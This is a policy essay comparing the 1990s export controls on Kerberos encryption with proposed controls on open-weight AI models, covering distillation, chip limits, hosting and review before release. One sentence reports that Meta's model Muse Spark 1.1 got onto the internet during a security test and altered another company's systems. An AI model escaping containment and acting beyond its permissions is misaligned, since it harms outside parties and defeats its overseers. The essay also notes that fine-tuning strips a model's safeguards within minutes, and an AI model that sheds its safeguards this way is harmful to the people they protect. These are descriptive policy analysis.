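By the end of 1996 foreigners could get Kerberos with encryption from public servers on at least three continents. When the government moved control of civilian encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department that December, President Clinton exempted encryption from Commerce's usual duty to consider whether equivalent products were available abroad. His order, which the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) quotes, stated that exports could do harm "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" from foreign sources. He added that the question of foreign availability could not go before a court without exposing classified information.

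The Bureau, the part of the Commerce Department that ran the EAR, also refused to apply the exclusion for published material to encryption software. It controlled source code on a disk, but not the same code printed in a book. The Bureau said it controlled such software because the software could encrypt, whatever information it might also convey.

DES itself became easier to export under a scheme meant to last two years. A company could export products with 56-bit keys, the length DES uses, if it promised to develop or market "recoverable" encryption, which would let officials with legal authority read users' data without their knowledge. The company had to submit a business plan and renew its permission every six months. This was a deal for manufacturers, and a university giving away source code had little to offer in return. The scheme ended early because the government relaxed the rules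 for 56-bit products in September 1998.

### The January 2000 rule

The change that mattered for Kerberos took effect on 14 January 2000. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) created a permission for publicly available source code, partly to take account of "open source" development. The table compares the two rules.

| | December 1996 | January 2000 |
|---|---|---|
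| Free encryption source code posted for anyone to download | Licence needed for every country except Canada | Allowed without review once the exporter notifies the Bureau |
| Commercial product with 56-bit keys | Review and a commitment to recoverable encryption | Review, with no such commitment |
| Checks on who downloads free source code | Precautions against foreign downloads | None |

To notify the Bureau, an exporter only had to email the web address or send a copy of the code by the time of posting, which the Bureau estimated would take five minutes. The exporter could not charge a fee or royalty for commercial products made with the code, or knowingly send the code to Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan or Syria. Posting it where people in those countries might download it did not count as knowingly sending it.

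The new provision was a standing permission to export this code, which remained subject to the EAR. The Bureau stayed wary of products with an "open cryptographic interface", its term for pluggable encryption, and excluded them from the main permission for commercial software unless they were going to a subsidiary of an American company. Free source code could have any interface. This exclusion for commercial software supports what exporters had believed about such interfaces when MIT took the calls out of Bones, though it is a later rule from a different department.

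### What MIT did with the new permission

MIT could now give the complete source of Kerberos to almost anyone, but others acted first. On 18 January, Johnson notified the Bureau in *Posting Kerberos on the World-Wide Web* (2000) that he would post the source of a Kerberos package called KerbNet without the download checks he had used until then. In December, Horowitz announced an unrestricted copy of MIT's current release for people outside the US in *Cryptography Publishing Project makes MIT Kerberos V5 release 1.2.1 available* (2000). His project existed to publish software that was difficult to get from its original developers, which suggests MIT was still restricting downloads almost a year after the law changed.

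MIT later changed how it packaged Kerberos. The *Kerberos Version 5, Release 1.2 Release Notes* describe source code split into three archives, one of which holds only the encryption library. The *Kerberos Version 5, Release 1.3 Release Notes* describe a single archive containing everything. MIT's undated notice *Exporting Kerberos* announces that MIT no longer restricts downloads to the United States and Canada, and warns that export laws may still apply.

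Groups that redistributed the software also benefited. In *Kerberos, again*, Giles (1999) had told the developers of Debian, a free operating system, that he had MIT's Kerberos 5 packaged and ready. He listed export law first among their past objections to it. A different volunteer started Debian's official package in October 2000. By August 2001, FreeBSD (2001) no longer treated its encryption code, which included Heimdal and OpenSSL, as export controlled. Certain publicly available compiled programs remained subject to the EAR until 2011, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Publicly Available Mass Market Encryption Software* (2011) removed them entirely.

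### Why the government gave way

Foreign versions of Kerberos had been available for more than nine years before the rule on source code changed, so their existence cannot have been enough to change it. The best evidence is the 1996 order, in which the president acknowledged that foreign products might exist but kept the controls anyway. In 1998 the government was still trying to restrict the foreign supply. That year it persuaded the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinate their export controls, to exempt only mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits from control. Members could interpret the agreement as they wished, and McLellan expected several to carry on much as before.

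Congress probably had more to do with the timing. Diffie and Landau (2000) recount in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that in 1999 a bill to loosen the controls passed all five House committees with jurisdiction over it. The bill was on its way to the floor when Vice President Gore announced, on 16 September, that the administration would change the regulations itself. This avoided a statute that would have taken the decision away from the administration. Gore was also running for president and wanted the support of Silicon Valley, where the controls were unpopular.

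A lawsuit also put pressure on the government to relax the controls. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, had won in two federal courts after arguing that the controls violated his right to publish source code. The new rule let the government ask for the case to be dismissed as moot before it could reach the Supreme Court. The armed forces also stood to benefit from looser controls, because they wanted to save money by buying ordinary commercial software, and manufacturers were reluctant to put strong encryption into products they could not export.

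Diffie and Landau give most weight to the internet, which created commercial demand for encryption and made software harder to contain. They worked for Sun Microsystems, which had a stake in the outcome, but the public record fits their account. The Bureau of Export Administration's file of comments on the January rule lists 19 submissions, most of them from companies, trade associations and law firms, including IBM, Microsoft, Hewlett-Packard and Sun.

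Foreign availability had its effect mainly through this commercial pressure. A free copy of eBones in Finland cost American companies little, but a foreign company selling strong encryption to banks could take customers from them. Diffie and Landau also argue that open-source software undermined a policy designed for finished products from identifiable manufacturers. If an open-source operating system left the United States without encryption, programmers abroad could add it far more easily than to a closed one. Young had added encryption to Bones in the same way, though nothing in the Bureau's explanation of its rule suggests that officials had Kerberos in mind.

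Foreign competition had its most direct effect later in 2000. In January the Bureau of Export Administration had promised that if the European Union freed encryption exports among its members and other chosen countries, the government would make sure American exporters were not at a disadvantage. European ministers announced such a change in June. On 17 July the Clinton administration dropped its own licence requirement for the same countries, and the Bureau put this into a final rule in October. The government was responding to what foreign companies would be allowed to sell, and MIT already had permission to publish Kerberos by then.

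## The case that controls on open weights would fail as they did for Kerberos

By 2000 the United States had largely given up controlling free encryption source code, and opponents of controls on AI models often predict the same outcome for them. The comparison came up again in June 2026, after the Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, apparently because of their hacking abilities. The security firm LMG Security subtitled its account of the order, *Washington Calls AI a Weapon* (2026), "Ghosts of the Crypto Wars", after the usual name for the encryption disputes of the 1990s. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, argued more broadly that export controls have worked far less well on software and data than on physical goods.

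### The parallel, part by part

| Kerberos in 1990 | An open-weight model |
|---|---|
| Bones, the version MIT could export | A model released with some ability withheld |
| DES and the calls to it | The withheld ability, such as writing working attacks on software |
| Young's patch and DES library | Fine-tuning that restores the ability, or a rival foreign model that has it |
| FTP servers in Australia and Finland | Websites that mirror the weights |

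Bones resembles a model that never learned a skill because its developer kept the relevant material out of training. A model that has the skill but refuses to use it is more like a complete copy of Kerberos with its encryption switched off, so whoever downloads it has much less to restore. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which training on a few dozen examples removed such safeguards within minutes.

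A rival foreign model is closer to Heimdal, the Swedish rewrite of Kerberos 5, than to eBones, because its makers do not need the American weights. The most cited example is Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026), Moonshot released the weights on 27 July 2026, and independent measures put the model within one generation of the American frontier. The White House has accused Moonshot of distilling K3 from Fable. If that is true, K3 lies between the two Kerberos cases, because Moonshot trained its own model but learned from the behaviour of a competing one.

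### The argument as premises

The case against controls rests on four premises:

1. Copying costs almost nothing, so nobody can recall a file after its release. A control would have to work through the law, which raises the question of whether export law can reach weights that anyone can download.
2. Skilled people abroad can supply what is missing. For AI models this depends on how hard it is to rebuild a withheld model, and on whether removed abilities and safeguards last after release.
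3. One uncontrolled source is enough, because everyone else can copy from it. This too depends on the reach of export law, since the source may be in a country that American rules do not bind.
4. The burden falls on law-abiding users and domestic developers. To test this, one has to ask what such controls delay, and whom they harm.

The conclusion is that a control on open weights would keep little from the people it was aimed at and would place a considerable burden on everyone else. Premises 1 to 3 support the claim that the control would not work. Someone could accept all three and still favour a control that caused a useful delay with little burden, so the argument also needs premise 4.

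### Copying

Opponents of controls largely agree about how easily weights can be copied. Stout (2026), of the International Center for Law and Economics, an American research group, describes weights in *Open Models, Closed Minds* as "infinitely replicable at nearly zero marginal cost". Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, writes that export controls work reasonably well on equipment that officials can trace but badly on files, and that weights "resemble encryption more than centrifuges". Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, say people usually draw the same lesson from the 1990s.

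Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, they would fill about 1.4 terabytes, roughly two million times the size of the full eBones package. Anyone with a good connection and a few disks can still copy the weights, but running the model takes far more hardware. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that Moonshot recommends 64 or more specialised chips, whereas a university could run eBones on the computers it already had. They conclude that a country needs its own computing capacity as well as the weights. Smaller models need less, and Gomes notes that people already run compressed versions of them on ordinary consumer hardware.

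### Supplying what is missing

Foreign users of Kerberos assumed that someone outside America could restore the encryption. Hessen (1990), in *encryption patches to bones.tar.Z*, wrote from Norway in April 1990 to ask for a patch that did so, more than four months before Young released eBones. Several people had told him that someone had announced one a couple of months earlier, on a server in England or France, but they could not remember which. This is hearsay, and no such patch has turned up, but it suggests that Young may not have been the first to restore the encryption. Five years later, when someone dismissed Bones as worthless, Newsham (1995), in *Re: Kerberos availability*, asked sarcastically whether "only us clever americans" could write software from a specification or add functions to a stripped program.

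For AI, opponents of controls mostly rely on what happened after the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in 2022. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of tightening controls, and that denying China chips may have sped this up by forcing Chinese companies to build cheaper models and give them away. They cite data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. Chinese open-weight models accounted for under 2% of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of the traffic among its top models in 2026.

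Those figures show that many customers like Chinese models, but price is a big reason. They can't show that the controls helped, because nobody knows how Chinese companies would have done with unlimited American chips. Stout has somewhat better evidence, a study by Ernest Liu and colleagues of a 2007 American rule that restricted certain exports to China. Imports of the targeted goods fell at first, but the affected Chinese firms and their suppliers then spent more on research and filed more patents in the controlled technologies. The study concerns physical goods, though, and a patent does not prove that a firm has caught up.

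### One uncontrolled source

A restriction in one country did little more than change where Kerberos users downloaded from, because they could switch servers when one became risky. In a 1994 warning about Australian law, which Young answered, an internet user told readers to download from Finland instead.

Graylin and Rosenwasser see the same pattern in June 2026. The day after the order against Anthropic, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it advertised as available across borders. Z.ai must have trained the model before the order, so the release is evidence that an alternative already existed, not that the order produced one. The release date doesn't show how good the alternative was, which matters more. The government retreated less than three weeks after the order. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, attributes the retreat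 to comparable abilities being available elsewhere. But Anthropic had also agreed to add safeguards, which may have been what the government wanted.

The June order is weak evidence about copying because Fable and Mythos were closed models. The order did cut people off from them, because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality and so shut out everyone. Foreigners could only switch to another model, not pass the weights to each other. R Street's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting one provider controls an ability or "only controls who can use it easily".

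The supply of substitutes also depends on China, where most of the strong open-weight models come from. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for openness and for encouraging open source. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi went on to call for security and controllability in the same speech, and argues that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance these aims with openness. If China stopped its companies from releasing weights, the existing files would stay in circulation, but foreign users would have to get the next generation of models elsewhere.

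### Who would bear the burden

Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race*, published soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, argues that a control would require American developers to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model. This would effectively end open release. A determined foreign buyer could still steal the file or get it through an intermediary, as buyers of controlled chips already do. The control would also do nothing about misuse by Americans.

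Graylin and Rosenwasser stress the harm to the companies. Up to 70% of the technical staff at the leading American laboratories were born abroad, they write, so a ban on foreign nationals bars many engineers from using the models they build. That figure overstates how many people the ban affects, because some of the foreign-born staff are now citizens. Two weeks after the order, the government also exempted Anthropic's own foreign employees from the ban for Mythos.

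Stout worries more about people who use open models than about the companies that sell closed ones. Stout argues that a ban on open-weight models would hinder safety research and cheap defensive tools, such as software that spots fraudulent emails, and would give a few American firms "a legally protected moat". Premise 4 therefore needs some care, because "domestic developers" do not all have the same interests. An order against a closed model hurts the company that sells it, while a ban on open-weight models would probably help that company and hurt the start-ups that build products on free weights.

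### How far the opponents agree

These writers share a conclusion about blanket controls, but they get there from different histories and want different things instead.

| | Main precedent | Preferred alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Graylin and Rosenwasser | Chip controls | Keep American models open to the world and regulate AI at home |
| Woodward and Rogoyski | Encryption controls and satellite navigation | Publish the criteria for restrictions and negotiate guaranteed access for allies |
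| Gomes | Encryption controls | Build checks into AI chips, under international oversight |
| Just Security | Chip controls | Assess each model and restrict the riskiest to vetted researchers |
| Stout | Controls on chips and other hardware | Have companies that sell access to models detect and stop abuse |

The Just Security essay objects to sorting people by nationality, but it suggests giving only vetted researchers access to a model that could help design biological weapons. That proposal can work only if premise 2 is false, at least for a while. If foreign developers could quickly rebuild any withheld model, withholding this one would achieve no more than an export control.

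Gomes accepts that licences and export controls can reduce real risks, especially where a model has extreme abilities. But he objects that restriction without a supervised alternative pushes people towards services and copies that nobody monitors. He would therefore shift control to hardware, which is physical and which very few companies make. Someone who wants to restrict AI could agree with nearly all of this.

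Woodward and Rogoyski only partly support this case. They state flatly that the encryption controls of the 1990s failed, but they are mainly concerned about countries that depend on American models. They reject the argument that these countries need not worry because controls on models are futile, replying that a restriction which eventually fails still "fails slowly". A country without the best models for months or years could suffer real harm in the meantime. That delay might encourage a government that wanted to hold back a rival. Stout and a separate article in Just Security also accept that export controls can buy time. They dispute that controls can deny access permanently, and American intelligence officials did not hold out hope of that for encryption either.

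### What Kerberos adds

None of the five works in the table builds its case on Kerberos. Woodward and Rogoyski and Gomes appeal to encryption controls in general. The best-known program in the history of those controls is PGP, which encrypts email. Its American author released it in 1991, and complete copies soon reached other countries. PGP is good evidence for premise 1, but it doesn't show whether foreigners could have supplied a missing part, because they received the whole program.

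The exporter of Kerberos complied with the control, and Young defeated its purpose without anyone having to violate it. The case is therefore a much closer match for a policy that allows only a reduced model to be released. Illegal copies of the full program also existed, but Young's work did not depend on them.

According to the record, the repair also amounted to roughly 7% of the compressed release and took about eight months. That time estimate could be too low or too high. Young may have started well before the eight months began, since he had written his DES library for the first version of Bones, according to the notice that Kolkowitz reposted. If Hessen's informants were right about the patch in England or France, somebody else needed much less time.

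For an AI model, the equivalent figures would be the cost of the training that restores an ability and the time lag between the original and the restored or rival model. That lag can grow if the original keeps improving. Young saw the same danger on a smaller scale. In the August 1990 message that Kohl forwarded to MIT's developers, Young wrote that he had heard a new version of Kerberos was coming and could "only hope" that the encrypted parts of the protocol would not change much. Luckily for him, Kerberos 4 changed so little that KTH could build on his release for years.

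## The case that model weights can be held back where code could not

Eric Young turned Bones into eBones by supplying a cipher that the US government had published thirteen years earlier. Nobody has written an equivalent description of what Fable or Kimi K3 learned in training, so some supporters of controls think Kerberos is a poor guide to AI. Others accept that nobody can recall released weights, and want governments to act before release or to control the chips and hosting services that a model needs.

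### Training cost and unwritten knowledge

Young could write his DES library, which was 33 kilobytes compressed, because the standard specified exactly what to compute. An AI developer has no such document. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) explains that training sets hundreds of billions or even trillions of weights, and that engineers cannot debug the result as they would lines of code. The paper, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes a draft treaty against building superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at every cognitive task.

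Anyone who wants to rebuild a withheld model therefore has to train one, which takes specialised chips. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations. Training DeepSeek-R1, already an old model by 2026 standards, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so those 16 chips would need about eight years, not counting failed experiments. Advanced developers use thousands of chips at once, which few organisations can afford.

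Developers also keep their methods secret. In *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, a submission to the US government, Withers (2024) suggested that growing costs and secrecy might lengthen the lag between the best models and comparable open-weight ones. In July 2026 the lag was still fairly short, at least for hacking. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months.

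Distillation may explain part of this. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a statement the company published in July 2026 that distillation can bring Chinese models within a few months of American ones, though not level with them. Anthropic competes with the developers of those Chinese models. Brookings, an American research institute, says that distillation improves a model only to a limited extent and that the Chinese developers' published papers contain genuine innovations. If Brookings is right, stopping distillation would lengthen the lag less than Amodei hopes.

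Some of the knowledge needed to train a model is unwritten, and engineers take it with them when they change jobs. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that controls can become largely ineffective as experts move to the countries with the best pay and the most powerful computers. The draft treaty would have governments interview AI researchers and track where they work. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, which kept Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs. Such measures could not have protected DES, because the standard was public.

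In one respect, though, imitating an AI model is easier than what Young did. His routines had to match MIT's exactly or a login would fail, whereas a rival model only has to be good enough at the withheld task. The cost of training from scratch also matters little to someone who already has a reduced model and wants to add what is missing. Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own open model in June 2026, according to a Lawfare article on the order against Anthropic. The city built it on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, so it did not have to pay for Qwen's training.

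### Delay as the goal

A control can be worthwhile even if people abroad eventually catch up. American intelligence officials saw the encryption controls this way. For AI, Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

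The value of a six-month delay depends on what defenders can do in that time. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. A few months' delay wouldn't give defenders enough time. It might help more against hacking, because a software company can sometimes fix a flaw within weeks.

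The draft treaty also contains the closest thing in this debate to a defence of the 1990s encryption controls. Scher and colleagues list the ITAR among their precedents for restricting AI research. They say the government used these rules until 1996 to keep private companies from developing and using encryption more widely. They also mention a 1951 law that lets US agencies order inventors not to disclose or even use an invention. Agencies have placed hundreds of these orders on cryptography-related patents.

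The claim is about the private sector as a whole, so eBones does not refute it. A defender of the controls could say that a skilled programmer in Queensland would always have got round them, and that what mattered was the encryption in ordinary commercial products.

### Review before release

Khawam (2026) worked on export controls as a State Department lawyer and is now at the Law Reform Institute. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, he accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. He argues that export controls can still work, but "only at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is a stage where a few companies handle something that everyone else needs.

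Khawam opens with the June order against Anthropic. Anthropic could comply by switching off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on its own servers, but Moonshot could not have done the same with Kimi K3 after releasing the weights.

A developer's last chance to hold a model back is just before release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered system in which a rigorous risk assessment would determine how openly a developer could release each model. The US government already has a looser arrangement under an executive order of 2 June 2026, which set up a framework for developers to give officials access to certain advanced models before public release. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) calls this review "not-so 'voluntary'", because the government can threaten a company with export controls.

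The programme apparently leaves out open-weight models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, thinks this is a mistake, though he considers a general ban on such models a terrible idea. His example is Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to release the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that should excuse Meta from the same testing.

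He answers two common objections:

- **People can strip the safeguards from an open model, so testing it with them in place is pointless.** MacCarthy replies that people can also get round a closed model's safeguards, through distillation or fine-tuning. This is true, but the company that runs a closed model can watch for such attempts and close accounts. Nobody can supervise a downloaded copy.
- **A ban on a model that fails its review would stop only law-abiding users.** MacCarthy replies that governments still ban guns and copyright infringement, and that a ban would drive a dangerous model underground, where ordinary companies would avoid it. Copyright is the better comparison, since it also concerns files that anyone can copy. The law has made such copying riskier but has not ended it.

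Amodei also wants mandatory testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, but he is less hopeful about bans. He argues that forbidding American businesses to use open-weight models would not reduce misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks. MacCarthy would ban only models that had failed a review, and would enforce the ban against the services that distribute and run them.

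The United States can review a Chinese model before its release only if the developer or the Chinese government cooperates. MacCarthy would make compliance a condition of selling in the United States, partly to give the US government something to bargain with. Amodei thinks limited cooperation is possible because China has its own interest in preventing AI-designed biological weapons.

Beijing has also been considering controls for its own reasons. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes an emerging policy under which developers could release basic models freely, the government would review frontier models, and the most sensitive would stay in China. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), cites a Reuters report that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss options for limiting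 foreign access, including a bar on public release. In October the Chinese government announced draft export controls. In CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, Vivek Chilukuri interpreted them as a possible shift away from China's long support for open weights and considered how this would affect other countries' ability to run AI without depending on foreigners.

If Chilukuri is right, the opponents' premise that one uncontrolled source is enough is weaker, because China is the main source. Other countries that don't want to depend on the United States or China would then have more reason to train their own models.

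Reviewers also have to be right the first time. The July CNAS essay warns that evaluators lack reliable ways to measure dangerous abilities, and that a model which passes a badly designed test spreads around the world. The State Department had an easier job with Bones, because MIT had deleted every call to DES and anyone could search the source code to confirm it. An evaluator can't search a weights file for the ability to write an attack on software, and has to infer from the model's answers whether the model has that ability.

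A review is of little use if someone steals the weights first. Developers of closed models have a better chance of preventing this than MIT had with the full Kerberos, which was on a public server. But securing the weights does not stop a hosted model's answers from crossing borders. An article in Just Security on AI outputs gives the example of a user in a restricted country who gets an American model to write code for a missile guidance system. People who distil a model also work from its answers.

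### Chips

Amodei would focus on restricting chips. He argues that China can make only a limited number of advanced chips, so it cannot train more powerful models than the United States unless it obtains American chips. He would ban the sale of these chips and of chipmaking equipment to China, and act against smuggling. Unlike a ban on open weights, these measures would also affect models that the Chinese government trained in secret for its army, which worry him most.

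The draft treaty goes much further and would apply to every country that signed it, starting with the United States and China:

- Nobody could train a new model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and training with more than 10<sup>22</sup> would need approval and monitoring.
- Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a facility open to inspectors.
- Nobody could use more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train an existing model further.

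The third rule is a response to models that are already public. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that exceeded the 10<sup>24</sup> limit as of mid-2025, many of them with open weights. They concede that nobody can stop people from using the open models, but they think governments could still prevent large modifications. By their figures, 16 H100s would take about ten weeks to reach the 10<sup>23</sup> limit. The treaty would not prevent the fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals, because that can take minutes.

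Chip controls may have encouraged the release of open weights. Cheung and Wang argue that Beijing supports open models partly to make up for its shortage of computing power. Leading Chinese AI founders say this shortage leaves China about two years behind, a much longer lag than the British estimate for hacking.

Published weights can also weaken the controls on chips. A country without enough chips to train an advanced model may have enough to run or fine-tune one that others have published. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American research group, told the US government in a public comment that China's reliance on open-source models gave it a way round existing export controls, in addition to smuggled hardware (FDD, 2025).

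The US government faced the same difficulty when it tried to control weights directly. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) describes a January 2025 rule that covered the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published ones. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington research group CSIS, warned that countries restricted by the rule would have an incentive to turn to open-source AI as an "escape hatch". The government abandoned the rule that May. The warning could be a reason to end the exemption or to drop controls on closed weights.

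### Hosting services

Few people can run the largest open models at home. Kimi K3 has a recommended minimum of 64 chips, so most users have to rent computers or buy access from a company that has them. Sharma describes this as the Chinese companies' business plan, which is to give the weights away and "sell the stack around it".

MacCarthy would use this dependence to enforce a ban. A user needs somewhere to get the weights, such as the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and somewhere to run them, such as the cloud services of Amazon, Google or Microsoft. All four companies are subject to American law. One proposal, published in War on the Rocks, is for Congress to extend software liability to the distribution of AI models, though it leaves open whether sites like Hugging Face should have to check what they host. Cloud services and app stores already screen some of the software they distribute.

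Kerberos users did not depend on data centres, since eBones ran on machines they already owned. MacCarthy's argument is therefore quite strong for models the size of K3 and weak for those that fit on a laptop. He acknowledges that American law cannot easily reach foreign data centres, which is why he wants an agreement with China.

### What would prove these arguments wrong

Each argument rests on claims that evidence could overturn:

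| Claim | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Outsiders cannot cheaply replace a withheld model | Developers with few chips and no access to the original's answers soon match it |
| Outsiders cannot restore an ability missing from a released model | Fine-tuning brings it back at low cost |
| A delay is worth having | Defenders need much longer than the delay lasts, or do not use it |
| Reviewers can stop dangerous releases | Models that passed turn out to be dangerous, or a country with capable developers does not review them |
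| Chips limit who can train advanced models | Smuggled or Chinese-made chips prove sufficient |
| Hosting services limit who can use them | Dangerous models run on ordinary computers, or foreign hosts serve everyone |

More efficient training would weaken several of these claims. If developers learned to train a dangerous model on a handful of chips, rebuilding one would be cheap and inspectors would have little to find. Scher and colleagues consider this likely enough that their proposed treaty would also restrict research into better training methods and more efficient chips.

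## How hard is it to rebuild a withheld model?

Foreign users of Kerberos never needed MIT's own DES routines, only routines that gave the same results. In the same way, a company that cannot get Fable or Mythos can manage without the weights if it has another model that does the same work. It could get one in four ways:

| Route | What the builder needs | Main expense | Nearest Kerberos case |
|---|---|---|---|
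| Independent training | Thousands of chips, data, and engineers with experience of large training runs | Chips, staff and failed experiments | None |
| Reproduction from published methods | The same, with papers to work from | Chips and staff | Heimdal, which followed a public specification |
| Distillation | A fairly capable model, and access to the withheld model's answers | Further training | Young's plan to check his DES routines against Digital's compiled ones |
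| Theft or a leak | A way into the developer's systems, or a helpful insider | Getting in | MIT's code on foreign servers |

Developers can combine these routes, as Moonshot did if the White House is right about Kimi K3.

### Training from scratch

The abandoned export rule of January 2025 gives an idea of the scale. It covered closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, as Woodward and Rogoyski note. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 H100 chips would take about 200 years to do that much arithmetic. To finish in three months, a developer would need

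(16 chips × 200 years) / 0.25 years = 12,800 chips

The chips would cost about $400 million at 2025 prices. The developer can reuse them for its next model, so a single training run costs much less than that, but the developer needs the chips before it can start. Young used computers that his university already had.

Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the cost of the most advanced models rises by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. They also say that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run such models. Few other countries could train a rival to Fable from scratch, however good their engineers were.

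Woodward and Rogoyski quote Stanford University figures showing that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. More of the people who know how to train a large model are presumably working outside the United States as a result.

### Working from published methods

Developers of open-weight models often publish papers on how they built them, which lets rivals skip some of the failed experiments. But a paper is a much less exact guide than RFC 1510, the Kerberos 5 specification. Heimdal's developers could check their work by logging in to somebody else's Kerberos server. An AI team that follows a paper often has to assemble its own training data because the original data is private. If the resulting model is weaker than the original, the team may not know which of its many choices made it weaker.

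A company that withholds a model for safety reasons may publish nothing useful about it. Its rivals then have to rely on what other developers have published and on knowing that such a model is possible, which itself helps. Whether or not the company publishes useful details, its rivals save on research but still need the chips.

### Theft and leaks

A thief doesn't need to know how the developer trained the model. Someone with access to a compressed model the size of Kimi K3 could copy it in about three hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Theft is the only route that produces an exact copy. In 2023 Meta let approved researchers download its first LLaMA model, and somebody posted the weights publicly about a week later.

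Stealing a withheld model's weights, unlike Young's work, involves no rebuilding. MIT's full Kerberos reached servers abroad in a similar way, as a leaked copy that fell behind MIT's releases. Stolen weights have the same drawback, because the thief gets one version and has to break in again for the next. Someone also has to provide the chips to run the model.

### How distillation copies a model without its weights

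A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. To distil one, an engineer sends it a large number N of questions, x<sub>1</sub> to x<sub>N</sub>, and saves its answers, y<sub>1</sub> to y<sub>N</sub>. The engineer then adjusts the weights θ of a second model to make those answers as probable as possible. In the simplest version, this means minimising

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log p<sub>θ</sub>(y<sub>i</sub> | x<sub>i</sub>)

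where p<sub>θ</sub>(y<sub>i</sub> | x<sub>i</sub>) is the probability that the second model gives to answer y<sub>i</sub> after question x<sub>i</sub>. The first model's weights do not appear in the formula, which is why distillation works on a closed model. The second model can have fewer weights in a different arrangement and still give similar answers.

The answers are fairly cheap. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) lists the model's price as $10 per million tokens (words or parts of words) of output and says this is half what Anthropic charges for Claude Opus 5.5. A billion tokens of answers from Opus 5.5 would therefore cost about $20,000. Most of the expense is in the second model, which must already be quite capable to learn much from a better one.

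The formula rewards the second model only for matching answers the engineer has collected. If the hosted service refuses a certain kind of question, the engineer has no good answers to collect, and the second model has to learn to answer those questions some other way.

Distillation resembles a clean-room copy in that the people building the second model never see inside the first. But a clean-room team works only from a description of the program, while distillation trains the new model on the original's outputs, including its mistakes. The leading American developers also forbid customers to train competing models on their models' outputs, whereas anyone was free to use the DES standard.

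Young planned to match his DES routines to Digital's compiled library "by brute force". This was a little like distillation, because he could see the library's results but not its source code. However, he knew what DES was supposed to compute, and every test had one correct result, so he was done once all the results agreed. An engineer distilling a model has no equivalent point at which the copy is complete.

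### How far behind are open-weight models?

To measure capability lag, researchers usually take an open-weight model's score on some test, find the first closed model that scored as high, and count the time between the two. This lag reflects the combined effect of all the ways to catch up, legal and illegal. Outsiders generally can't tell how much of a model's ability came from distillation.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a general index that puts models from different years on a common scale, and counted only closed models that the public could use. The research group Epoch AI has its own general index and a separate one for hacking. Barry used the hacking index in October 2026 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

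The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran its own tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which it published in July 2026. It gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and had them attack simulated computer networks. Lyptus Research, whose results appear in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*, compared models by how long a human would need to do the hacking tasks the models could complete. An analysis on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models?*, combined 17 tests of various abilities.

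| | What the tests covered | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days on 3 December 2026 |
| Epoch AI | General ability | The best since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
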